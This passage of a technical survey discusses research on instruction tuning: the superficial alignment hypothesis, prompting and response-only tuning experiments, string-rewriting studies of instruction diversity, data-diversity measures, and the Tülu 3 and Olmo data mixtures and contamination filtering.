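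If tuning only selects a format, a good prompt might do the same. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had a tuned model answer a question. At each position in the answer, they gave its base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

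In 1,000 answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, 77.7 percent of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2 percent were among its top three. Most of the larger differences involved words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and differences became rarer later in the answer.

These figures can make tuning look less important than it is. In a 200-token answer, 77.7 percent agreement still leaves about 45 tokens that the base model would have chosen differently, and a single token can decide whether the answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model must add up the cost of some pastries. Llama 2 Chat correctly wrote $694, but its base model would have chosen an 8 in place of the 6.

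Lin and colleagues then tried to do without tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples before the user's question, for a total of 1,011 tokens. The examples imitate the style of ChatGPT, with an engaging opening, a numbered list and a short summary. Model judges graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety:

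| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three examples nearly closed the gap for the smallest Llama and more than closed it for the largest. However, GPT-4 did most of the grading, and it may favor answers in a style modeled on its own and ChatGPT's. Lin and colleagues add that models may still need tuning for coding, mathematics and interactive agent tasks.

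A follow-up, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), tested URIAL with more base models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. URIAL was competitive on the first turn, but it matched the official tuned versions only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which Lin and colleagues had also used. On the second turn it did significantly worse, possibly because its examples have only one turn. LIMA had the same weakness before Zhou and colleagues added the 30 conversations.

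### Tuning without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found that a model can learn to follow instructions from data that contains no instructions. They tuned 7-billion-parameter models on LIMA's responses with the prompts left blank, and compared them with models tuned on both prompts and responses, using AlpacaEval with a correction for answer length. The response-only version of Llama 2 won 43.3 percent of comparisons and the base model won 2.4 percent, where 50 percent would mean equal quality.

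Hewitt and colleagues explain this with another measurement. They gave base models an instruction and compared the probabilities of the correct response and a response to some other instruction. Llama 2 gave the correct one a higher probability in 80.4 percent of cases, slightly more often than after instruction tuning (77.4 percent). It knew which response belonged to which instruction, but it gave all such responses very low probabilities. With invented numbers, and only three possible continuations of "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", tuning on responses alone might work like this:

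| Continuation | Base model | After both responses become 1,000 times likelier relative to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Another request, for a cake recipe | 98.9% | 8.2% |
| A tiramisu recipe | 1.0% | 83.4% |
| A letter to a landlord | 0.1% | 8.3% |

The tuning favors both responses equally, but the recipe wins because the base model already ranked it above the letter.

Even good general responses turned out to be unnecessary. Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on a single narrow task and tested them on AlpacaEval's ordinary requests. These are the percentages of comparisons won against the normally tuned models:

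| Tuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Math word problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model trained only to write poems still wrote an ordinary explanation when asked how the US states got their names. The chess model was the exception and answered nearly everything with chess moves.

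Finally, they adjusted Llama 2's token probabilities with three handwritten rules, without changing its parameters. One rule makes the end marker more likely as the response gets longer, another penalises repeated tokens, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 specific tokens at every step. The adjusted model won 24.4 percent of comparisons, or 10.4 percent without the end-marker rule. This fits the idea that much of what tuning does is get the model to start and stop an answer properly.

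These experiments show that basic instruction following is easy to bring out, but the standard was low. A win rate of 24 percent means losing about three in four comparisons to a small model tuned on about 1,000 examples. None of the tests required difficult reasoning, where critics of the hypothesis have found the clearest gains from more training.

### Evidence that tuning adds more than style

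Raghavendra and colleagues tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, two-step questions or instruction following. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply the score by about 1.15, taking an accuracy of 40 percent to 46. Such a law can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy can't pass 100 percent, but the models showed no plateau like LIMA's.

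They also had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers. Formatting errors fell quickly and nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the data grew to 1,000 examples and beyond, an improvement that a test of format alone would have missed.

This refutes the prediction that a handful of examples is always enough, but it does not show that the later examples taught the model a new ability. They might have taught it to use existing skills more reliably, a possibility Raghavendra and colleagues allow for.

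Their evidence on knowledge is more direct. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended and tuned models on them. The base model's accuracy on two-step questions about these events rose from 12 to 37 percent, so tuning can add facts that a model then uses. They also report that a model first tuned on two-step reasoning learned the news better, reaching 55 percent. But that model started at 27 percent, so its gain of 28 points was only slightly more than the base model's 25.

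LIMA's plateau did not appear with all chat data either. Li and colleagues generated instructions for passages of web text and measured how often a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on the resulting examples beat text-davinci-003 as they added data. Adding unselected examples did not help, but adding examples that the model itself had rated highly kept raising the win rate, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

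At 65 billion parameters, their model won 83.7 percent of comparisons after training on about 45,000 examples, while LIMA won 62.7 percent. Zhou and colleagues had also used filtered data, so filtering alone can't explain why one curve rose and the other stayed flat. The web passages probably covered a wider range of requests than Stack Exchange, and head-to-head comparisons may detect differences that a six-point scale misses. Since GPT-4 judged these comparisons, part of the improvement could again be in style.

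Chen and colleagues tried to measure the superficial part of tuning directly. A language model's last layer converts its internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained only this layer of the Llama 2 base models to imitate Llama 2 Chat and left all earlier layers unchanged. They reasoned that any gain from this must come from restyling the output. The table compares the percentages of correct math answers and of informative, true answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

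| Version of Llama 2 | Math, 7B | Math, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9 | 17.7 | 41 | 50 |
| Tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| Last layer only | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

Changing the last layer recovered, on average, 58 percent of Llama 2 Chat's gain in math and 78 percent of its gain on TruthfulQA. It also eliminated toxic and unsafe answers in the tests as completely as full tuning did. The remaining gap in math suggests that tuning also changed how the model works through a problem. But Llama 2 Chat had reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them made the difference.

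The more recent *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training also changed weights in early layers and affected how the question draws on the text it refers to. Some models, including Gemma 3, ended up with less information available at the position where they answer. The paper concludes that the hypothesis may hold for how a model represents a text, but not for the model as a whole.

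### Measuring superficiality in bits

Much of this dispute depends on words that Zhou and colleagues did not define. For example, if a model solves 15 percent of math problems before tuning and 47 percent afterwards, it is unclear whether it had the capability all along. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace this question with one about the length of a computer program.

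Take a task T, a target score d, and a pretrained model with parameters θ. The task's complexity, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches the target:

C(T at score d | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P, using θ, on T ≥ d }

The length includes only the additional program, not the model itself. In this form, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks would need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

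Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that work. Every program they found gives an upper limit on the true complexity. They counted the bits in a Python script and in whatever it needs to adapt the model, which could be one of three things:

- a prompt with instructions or worked examples
- training examples, on which the program first tunes the model
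- the values of a small set of added parameters

They counted software libraries as zero bits and measured text by its compressed size. A model can compress text using its own predictions, so a token to which it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three, so a prompt the model predicts well adds very little to the total.

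They tested the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and two sizes of OLMo3, using versions from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Some of the results were:

| Model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits | 72.2% |
| OLMo3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million bits | 78.4% |
| OLMo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 bits | 34.43 BLEU |
| All three | IFEval | just over 10 million bits | highest reached |

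Without adaptation, none of the models solved more than 29.6 percent of the math problems, and OLMo3-7B's translations scored 22.63. The program that took OLMo3-32B to 72.2 percent is only 545 bytes long, and most of that is probably code. Most of the shortest programs were prompting programs, which need 463 bytes for the script alone. If this was one of them, its compressed prompt was only about 80 bytes long.

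Going from 72.2 to 78.4 percent took about 275 times as many bits. SmolLM3's math score stopped rising only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the space needed to store all 3 billion of its parameters at 16 bits each, so a program of that size effectively contains a new model. After post-training, however, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference for either SmolLM3 or OLMo3-7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easy to reach. They note that the post-training data for both models included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the effect.

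They use this framework to answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can be enough to reach one score on a task while a higher score requires a long one, so a score that keeps rising with more data is compatible with the hypothesis. They also reject Chen and colleagues' test, because they see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if the last layer can extract it. In their own experiments, training that layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

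The first reply is convincing, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Without a threshold, it is hard to see what result would refute the hypothesis. They also can't estimate how long a program would have to be without the model, so they can't measure how much the model contributes.

Program length also doesn't account for the amount of computation. A few lines of code could have a model practice math for weeks against an automatic checker and learn methods it never used before. By this definition the adaptation would be tiny, even though most people would say the model had learned something new.

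*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) centers the debate on whether training raises the likelihood of behavior the model could already produce or extends what it can produce. Supervised fine-tuning can do either, depending on the demonstrations. LIMA's 30 conversations seem to have made existing behavior more likely. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, most of them about reasoning, may have extended what the smaller models could produce, though nobody has shown that those models could not have reached the same solutions without them.

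### Instructions in the pretraining data

The hypothesis also assumes that pretraining and instruction tuning use different data, which is no longer always true. Developers now often mix instructions and worked solutions into pretraining. A base model that needs only a short prompt to solve math problems may have learned to solve them from the same kind of examples that others use for tuning.

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, measured the effect of such data. They built a pretraining dataset of 211 billion tokens from openly licensed and other legally low-risk sources, including a large share of instruction, reasoning and math examples. They then trained models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, with one part of the mixture removed at a time. The scores are fractions of 1, and MBPP is a set of short programming problems:

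| Pretraining data | GSM8K | MBPP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Without web text | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Without instruction, reasoning and math data | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Removing the instruction, reasoning and math data cut the model's score on math problems from 0.47 to 0.03, while removing the web text did much less harm. The drop in the math score doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction format, because the full dataset includes GSM8K's own training examples and the ablation removed ordinary math data along with the instructions. On IFEval, the model trained without the instruction data scored slightly higher. In this experiment, the added data seems to have taught the model to solve problems rather than to follow format constraints, which is nearly the reverse of tuning's role under the hypothesis.

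This complicates any test of the hypothesis on a recent base model. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments on an early version of OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, and got similar results. Outside researchers can't make the same check on a model whose pretraining data is secret.

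## String rewriting: an experiment that varies only the number of instructions

Adding tasks to a real instruction dataset nearly always adds examples and subject matter too, and the new responses may be better or worse than the old ones. FLAN's added clusters and the 757 training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions therefore raised scores without showing exactly what had helped. LIMA's test of diversity had a similar problem. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) avoided it by using an artificial task in which the number of instructions and the number of inputs could be set separately. A program computed every response, so all of them were correct.

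### Replacing one string with another

Each instruction is a rule such as "replace ab with c", and each input is a string of lowercase letters. The model has to replace the leftmost match and copy everything else. If there is no match, it has to return the input unchanged:

| Rule | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| ab → c | dabfab | dcfab |
| ab → c | bada | bada |

The first input contains "ab" twice, and only the first occurrence changes. The second contains both letters, but never an "a" directly followed by a "b". The main experiments used much longer rules, with 20-letter patterns in 50-letter inputs. About 2 × 10²⁸ such patterns exist, so memorising the training rules does not help with a new one.

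Zhang and colleagues chose this task because it is the basic step of a Markov algorithm, which is an ordered list of rules for replacing parts of a string. At each step, the first rule that matches any part of the string is applied to its leftmost match. This repeats until a stop rule is applied or no rule matches. For example, the single rule "ba → ab" sorts a string of a's and b's, turning "bba" into "bab" and then "abb". With enough rules and a few extra symbols, a Markov algorithm can carry out any computation that a computer can.

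This link supports less than it may seem to. The models learned to apply one given rule once, but running an algorithm also requires choosing the right rule from a list and making no mistakes over many steps. A model that gets 99 percent of rewrites right would complete 100 of them without error only 37 percent of the time. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), a later version of the work, acknowledges this difficulty. More fundamentally, learning to apply a rule does not teach a model to combine rules into an algorithm, just as understanding a logic gate does not teach someone to design a processor, even though any digital circuit can be built from one kind of gate.

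### A threshold between 300 and 1,000 rules

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained small, six-layer GPT-2 models from scratch. They gave each model a million examples and varied only the number of different rules among them. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples, all with rules that were not in the training data.

| Training rules | Examples per rule | Result on new rules |
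|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | More than 3,300 | Never generalises |
| About 400 | 2,500 | Accuracy rises sharply |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Generalises |
| 100,000 | 10 | Generalises |

Accuracy stays flat up to 300 rules, rises steeply around 400, and remains high from 1,000 rules upward, even when each rule has only a few examples.

The results were similar when some inputs contained no match. Models trained on few rules copied every input, so they scored perfectly on inputs without a match and failed on the rest. A combined score would have hidden this failure. Models trained on about 400 or more rules handled both kinds of input, and it made little difference whether 10 or 50 percent of the training examples had no match.

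A likely explanation is that a model can memorise the replacements for 300 rules, especially over 50 passes through the data. With 100,000 rules, it is easier to learn to read the replacement from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but researchers have found a similar threshold in models that infer a task from examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) summarises that work as showing that a model trained on too few tasks can only memorise them.

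### Number of rules or examples per rule?

The experiment changes two quantities, because adding rules while the total number of examples is fixed leaves fewer examples of each rule. As Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, it is impossible to vary the number of tasks while holding both the total and the number of examples per task constant.

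Yan, Yang and Zhong show why this matters in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026). They trained small models on sequences from hidden sources, such as dice with different biases. As they added sources, the models shifted from recognising known sources to estimating new ones from the sequence. But when they kept the data per added source fixed, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. In their setting, a model apparently learned to estimate new sources because it saw too little of each training source to memorise it.

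If the same is true of string rewriting, models trained on 300 rules may have failed partly because they saw each rule so often. The threshold of 400 rules could then change with the total number of training examples. The practical conclusion still holds, because models clearly learned more from a million examples spread over 1,000 rules than from a million spread over 300.

### Rules and inputs of different kinds

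Zhang and colleagues next restricted the rules to three families of pattern. One repeats each letter (aaabbbccc), another repeats a block (abcabc), and the third alternates a block with its mirror image (abccbaabc). They trained models on patterns with three to six repetitions and tested them on patterns with fewer.

Models trained on a single family scored zero on the less repetitive patterns, although they could apply new rules with as many repetitions as in training. Training on both repeated letters and repeated blocks did not help. Models trained on all three families did generalise, with high accuracy with 5,000 rules but zero accuracy with 500. Having many rules is therefore not enough if they are all alike. The researchers report only one pair of families, so two might have been enough if one of them was the mirrored kind.

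Variety in the inputs mattered as well. In another experiment, the pattern to replace occurred between 1 and 20 times in each test input. These are the accuracies for models trained on different numbers of occurrences:

| Occurrences in training inputs | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
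| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Models trained on 500 rules with varied inputs reached an accuracy of 0.62, within the range for models trained on 1,000 rules with uniform inputs. This is further evidence that the threshold depends on the rest of the data.

Zhang and colleagues also distributed the million examples unevenly among the rules, to imitate real datasets, which have a few common tasks and many rare ones. Models with 10,000 or more rules lost little accuracy, but with 1,000 rules accuracy fell steeply once the distribution became too lopsided. They explain that rules making up less than 0.1 percent of the data are barely visible to the model, which leaves fewer than 500 effective rules. This can't be quite right, because each rule in an even set of 10,000 makes up only 0.01 percent of the data, and models trained on such a set generalised well. Accuracy may instead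 have fallen because the common rules take up most of the training and are easy to memorise.

### Pretrained models

Llama 2 can already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues gave it a harder task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the new word by shifting each letter along the alphabet. Replacing "cat" with "dog" and shifting by one turns "The cat slept" into "The eph slept". After tuning on few instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model solved only the cases where nothing needed replacing. It improved as the number of instructions grew, with the total fixed at 40,000 examples.

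*Only-IF* (2024), the longest version of the work, tuned Mistral-7B to apply algebraic identities. Given a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), for example, the model has to find a difference of squares inside a longer expression and rewrite it. With the number of training examples fixed at 50,000, including more identities again improved accuracy on new ones. The paper also tested models trained to specialise in a few identities on more deeply nested expressions. Using some of the training examples for other identities improved these models' performance up to a point, beyond which it reduced performance.

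They found the same trade-off in programming. Starting with 20,000 coding examples, they replaced some with general instructions from Alpaca. These are average percentages of problems solved on HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both:

| Coding examples | General examples | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeQwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
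| 17,000 | 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models did best when a tenth of the data was general, and DeepSeek-Coder lost nearly all the benefit when the share rose to a quarter. The best proportion is uncertain because the differences are small. DeepSeek-Coder's gain comes almost entirely from HumanEval and its stricter version, and its six-point rise on HumanEval is about 10 of 164 problems. The two models' scores with 4,000 general examples are also identical on all four tests, which looks like a copying error. Still, both models improved with every mixture, so a little general data probably helps.

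For a general-purpose model, the team started with UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and added OpenOrca, an open dataset of model-written answers to FLAN's questions. They tuned Mistral-7B on several combinations:

| Training data | Overall | Instruction following | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
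| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 70,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 46.1 | 40.8 | 51.9 |

Training on 20,000 varied examples gave a higher overall average than training on 80,000 similar ones, but the advantage comes from IFEval. That test measures whether a model follows checkable constraints, which UltraInteract does little to prepare it for. On the other tests, the average was 2.6 points higher with the larger, narrower dataset. The version published in 2025, *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, concludes that diversification is worthwhile for general models at every budget. The overall averages support this, but the case is much weaker for anyone who mainly wants mathematics and coding. With 60,000 examples in total, replacing a third of UltraInteract with Alpaca lowered the average on the other tests from 50.4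 to 47.9.

### Does the threshold apply to large models?

The step in the curve probably doesn't carry over to ordinary instruction tuning. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch has to learn how to find a pattern and copy text from the rules it is trained on. A large base model has already learned this, along with many tasks, so it has less to learn from tuning. Hewitt and colleagues got ordinary answers from a model tuned only on poems, which would be impossible if every model needed hundreds of kinds of instruction. In the experiments with Super-NaturalInstructions, scores rose steadily with each doubling of the number of tasks, without a jump.

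Current datasets are also far past any such threshold. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes about 1.08 billion synthetic instructions made from 4.3 million templates, with no template producing more than 0.09 percent of them. At that scale, which instructions a dataset contains matters more than whether there are enough.

Meng and colleagues found an example of this, also in small models trained from scratch. They trained models on 1 to 16 tasks with whole numbers, then gave each model 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one. A model trained on four tasks got 0.3 percent right, and a model trained on eight got 72 percent. The eight tasks included finding the number after a given one, and without that task the score was 17 percent. The model trained on 16 tasks scored 21 percent, even though its training also included that task. Doubling its training raised the score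 to 36 percent, so less training per task explains only part of the drop from 72 percent.

Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that training on a larger and more varied set of constraints helped models meet new ones. But Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, found that models trained only on exactly verifiable constraints consistently outperformed models trained on a mix of these and vaguer ones. Variety can evidently do more harm than good if it makes the training signal less reliable.

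### Measuring diversity

Counting rules works when a program generates them, but real instructions need another measure. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, compared 11 existing ones, which fall into three groups:

- Lexical measures look at vocabulary, such as the share of words that are different.
- Distance measures convert each example to a vector that represents its meaning, and calculate how far apart the vectors are.
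- Distribution measures check how well a dataset covers all the topics in a larger pool.

Researchers built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, tuned Llama 3 8B on them and used GPT-4 to grade the results. Lexical measures of diversity barely correlated with performance. Distance measures gave datasets full of outliers scores that were too high, while distribution measures did not account for how distinct the individual examples were.

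Their own measure, NovelSum, adds up the novelty scores of all the examples. Each score is a weighted sum of the example's distances to all the others, with weight 1 for the nearest, 1/2 for the next, and so on. Suppose one example has neighbours at distances 0.1 and 0.9, and another has two neighbours at 0.5. A plain sum gives 1.0 for both, but the weighted sum gives 0.55 for the first, which is nearly a duplicate, and 0.75 for the second. NovelSum also stretches distances in crowded areas such as mathematics and code, where a model can still learn different things from similar-looking examples.

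NovelSum's correlation with performance was 0.97. However, some of the datasets consisted largely of duplicates, and such extreme cases make a high correlation easier to reach. NovelSum may rank the reasonable datasets that a developer would choose between less accurately.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, a study published at the AAAI conference in 2026, separated three levels of diversity. They counted the topics of whole texts, the tags that describe parts of a text (such as its subject or intent), and the different tokens of medium frequency, which carry most of the meaning. They measured each level in the instructions and, separately, in the responses. One model rewrote the responses to all 117,000 instructions in their pool, to keep quality even. They then tuned Llama 2 7B on sets of fixed size and compared its answers with those of a model tuned on 10,000 random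 examples, on a scale where 50 means equal. The table gives the fitted change in score from the least to the most diverse set:

| What varies | 10,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.5 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Tags of responses | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +10.1 |

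Models scored higher when the responses had more varied tokens, but lower when the instructions did. Li and colleagues point out that the loss covers only response tokens, so variety there affects training directly. They suspect that recurring phrases in the instructions help the model recognise what to do. Longer responses also correlated with higher scores, but the effect of token diversity remained when they held response length at about 500 tokens.

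The result for response tokens is the least expected, and it seems fragile. The clear relationship disappeared when Li and colleagues counted words instead of tokens, which is odd if a varied vocabulary is what helps. Yang and colleagues had also found word counts to be of little use. The main judge was the same model that had written the training responses, although other judges broadly agreed with it. Both studies graded answers to open-ended requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on instructions unlike any in training, so neither study repeats their test on real data.

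## The Tülu 3 data pool: choosing and mixing instruction data at scale

Yang and colleagues tested their diversity measure on sets of 10,000 examples. The developer of a general assistant has to choose among millions, and the model has to do many things well. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes one such effort in unusual detail. The team, mainly from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and published the data, the code and the model from each stage. At the time, none of the 50 top-ranked models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had public post-training data.

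### A mixture built skill by skill

The team began with a list of skills and chose benchmarks for each. To find the weak points, they tuned Llama 3.1 on their previous mixture, Tülu 2. For each weak skill they gathered public datasets, generated new examples, and trained a model for that skill alone, ignoring everything else. Its score gave a rough upper limit. They then combined the skill mixtures and adjusted the result over several rounds, adding data where a skill lagged and cutting very large datasets. The final data mixture has 939,344 examples:

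| Skill | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11% |
| Languages other than English | 100,000 | 11% |
| Exact constraints, such as a set number of paragraphs | 29,980 | 3% |

Most of the chat data comes from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Most of the knowledge data comes from Longpre and colleagues' Flan Collection. About 285,000 examples are new and were written by models. A model asked repeatedly for a math problem tends to produce similar ones, so the team gave GPT-4o a different persona each time, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a problem to match. They had about 250,000 personas to choose from.

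### Removing one source at a time

Lambert and colleagues then retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with one source missing. The average covers 12 test scores:

| Training data | Average | Most affected test | Its score, with and without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | | |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | AlpacaEval | 12.4 → 7.5 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | IFEval | 72.8 → 53.6 |
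| Without math data | 58.2 | GSM8K | 76.2 → 64.1 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | Safety | 93.1 → 74.7 |

The drops in the average look small, but they are real. Five training runs that differed only in their random seed scored between 59.8 and 60.1. (At 70 billion parameters, three seeds ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so a single run at that size could easily hide an effect like these.)

For the math, safety and persona data, most of the drop comes from the tests the data was meant to improve. Removing WildChat, by contrast, lowered ten of the 12 scores, most of them slightly, so varied real requests seem to help a little with nearly everything.

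The paper says that the persona data improved all the skills it targeted, but the GSM8K score was slightly higher without it (76.8 against 76.2). The persona data makes up about 220,000 of the 334,000 math examples, so the other 114,000 were apparently enough for grade-school problems. The gain on IFEval is also harder to interpret, because the team wrote its constraint data to cover the same 25 constraint types as the test.

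They also trained on smaller samples of the mixture. The average score kept rising up to the full 939,344 examples, whereas LIMA's grades had leveled off. GSM8K improved a lot, although TruthfulQA got worse.

### Keeping test questions out

Public datasets often contain benchmark questions, sometimes with only the numbers changed. Lambert and colleagues looked for sequences of eight tokens that appear in both a training prompt and a test question. They counted a test question as leaked if the sequences it shared with a single training prompt covered more than half its tokens. For example, if a 20-token test question shares a run of 12 tokens with a training prompt, the overlap is 60 percent and the question counts as leaked. If the longest shared run is seven tokens, the overlap is zero.

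The Tülu 3 team considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2 percent of any test. They dropped the whole dataset or, if that hurt the model too much, only the matching examples. They removed 11.3 percent of the examples in NuminaMath-TIR, a set of math solutions, for this reason. Scores fell slightly after these rounds of cleaning.

The method misses paraphrases. The team also tried comparing the meanings of questions, but couldn't tell a reworded test question from a different one on the same subject. As a second safeguard, they set aside some benchmarks and didn't look at their scores during development.

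### What the successors changed

The institute used the recipe for its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) kept most of it but focused on permissively licensed data and lengthened the final stage of reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) changed more. Its mixture for the Instruct model, which answers directly, has 2.15 million examples, including about 228,000 that show the model calling software tools. The mixture still includes about 90,000 FLAN prompts. A separate Think model learned from 2.27 million examples, most of which contain long reasoning written by other models, such as DeepSeek's R1.

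They also turned the ablation around. They started from a base mixture of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one source, which is much cheaper than retraining on everything. Here the sources interfered with one another:

| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 30.1 | 23.2 | 61.7 | 5.8 |
| With math data | 39.7 | 18.3 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
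| With constraint data | 42.2 | 14.6 | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| With WildChat | 32.2 | 23.2 | 59.7 | 19.2 |

Constraint data raised the GSM8K score more than math data did. On MATH, a harder test, math data raised the score from 6.6 to 14.2, while constraint data raised it only to 7.9. Both kinds of data lowered the programming score. The added source can make up half the training data in these runs, which probably exaggerates the side effects. By comparison, no source removed in Tülu 3's ablations was more than about a third of the mixture.

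The recipe has since become somewhat more stable. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applies it to a model with a different architecture and reuses Olmo 3's Instruct data unchanged for supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The only change to the data is that the Think model's examples now include tool use too.

### How much comes from the supervised stage

These projects report scores after each stage of post-training:

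| Model | Measure | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Average | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | Average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |

Tülu 3's two later stages together added between 3 and 5 points. Calculating the supervised stage's exact share would require the base model's score on the same tests, which untuned models often fail only because of formatting. Comparing supervised mixtures gives a better indication of what the data contributes. Replacing the Tülu 2 mixture with Tülu 3's raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 48.3 to 60.1, more than twice the gain from both later stages together.

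Olmo 3 shows that the supervised stage's share also depends on the kind of answer. The Instruct model starts from the Think model's supervised version, which solved 69.6 percent of the AIME problems. Further tuning on direct answers reduced this to 6.7 percent, and later stages raised it to 44.3 percent, so it's hard to say how much of the final score came from the supervised stage. Starting from the Think version still helped, raising an early Instruct model's average from 44.5 to 47.8.

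Ettinger and colleagues also seem to have found a limit to what a model can learn by imitating another. Their supervised Think model got worse when they tuned it further on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, but the same responses were useful in preference tuning, where the team paired each with a clearly worse response.

### Scoring examples automatically

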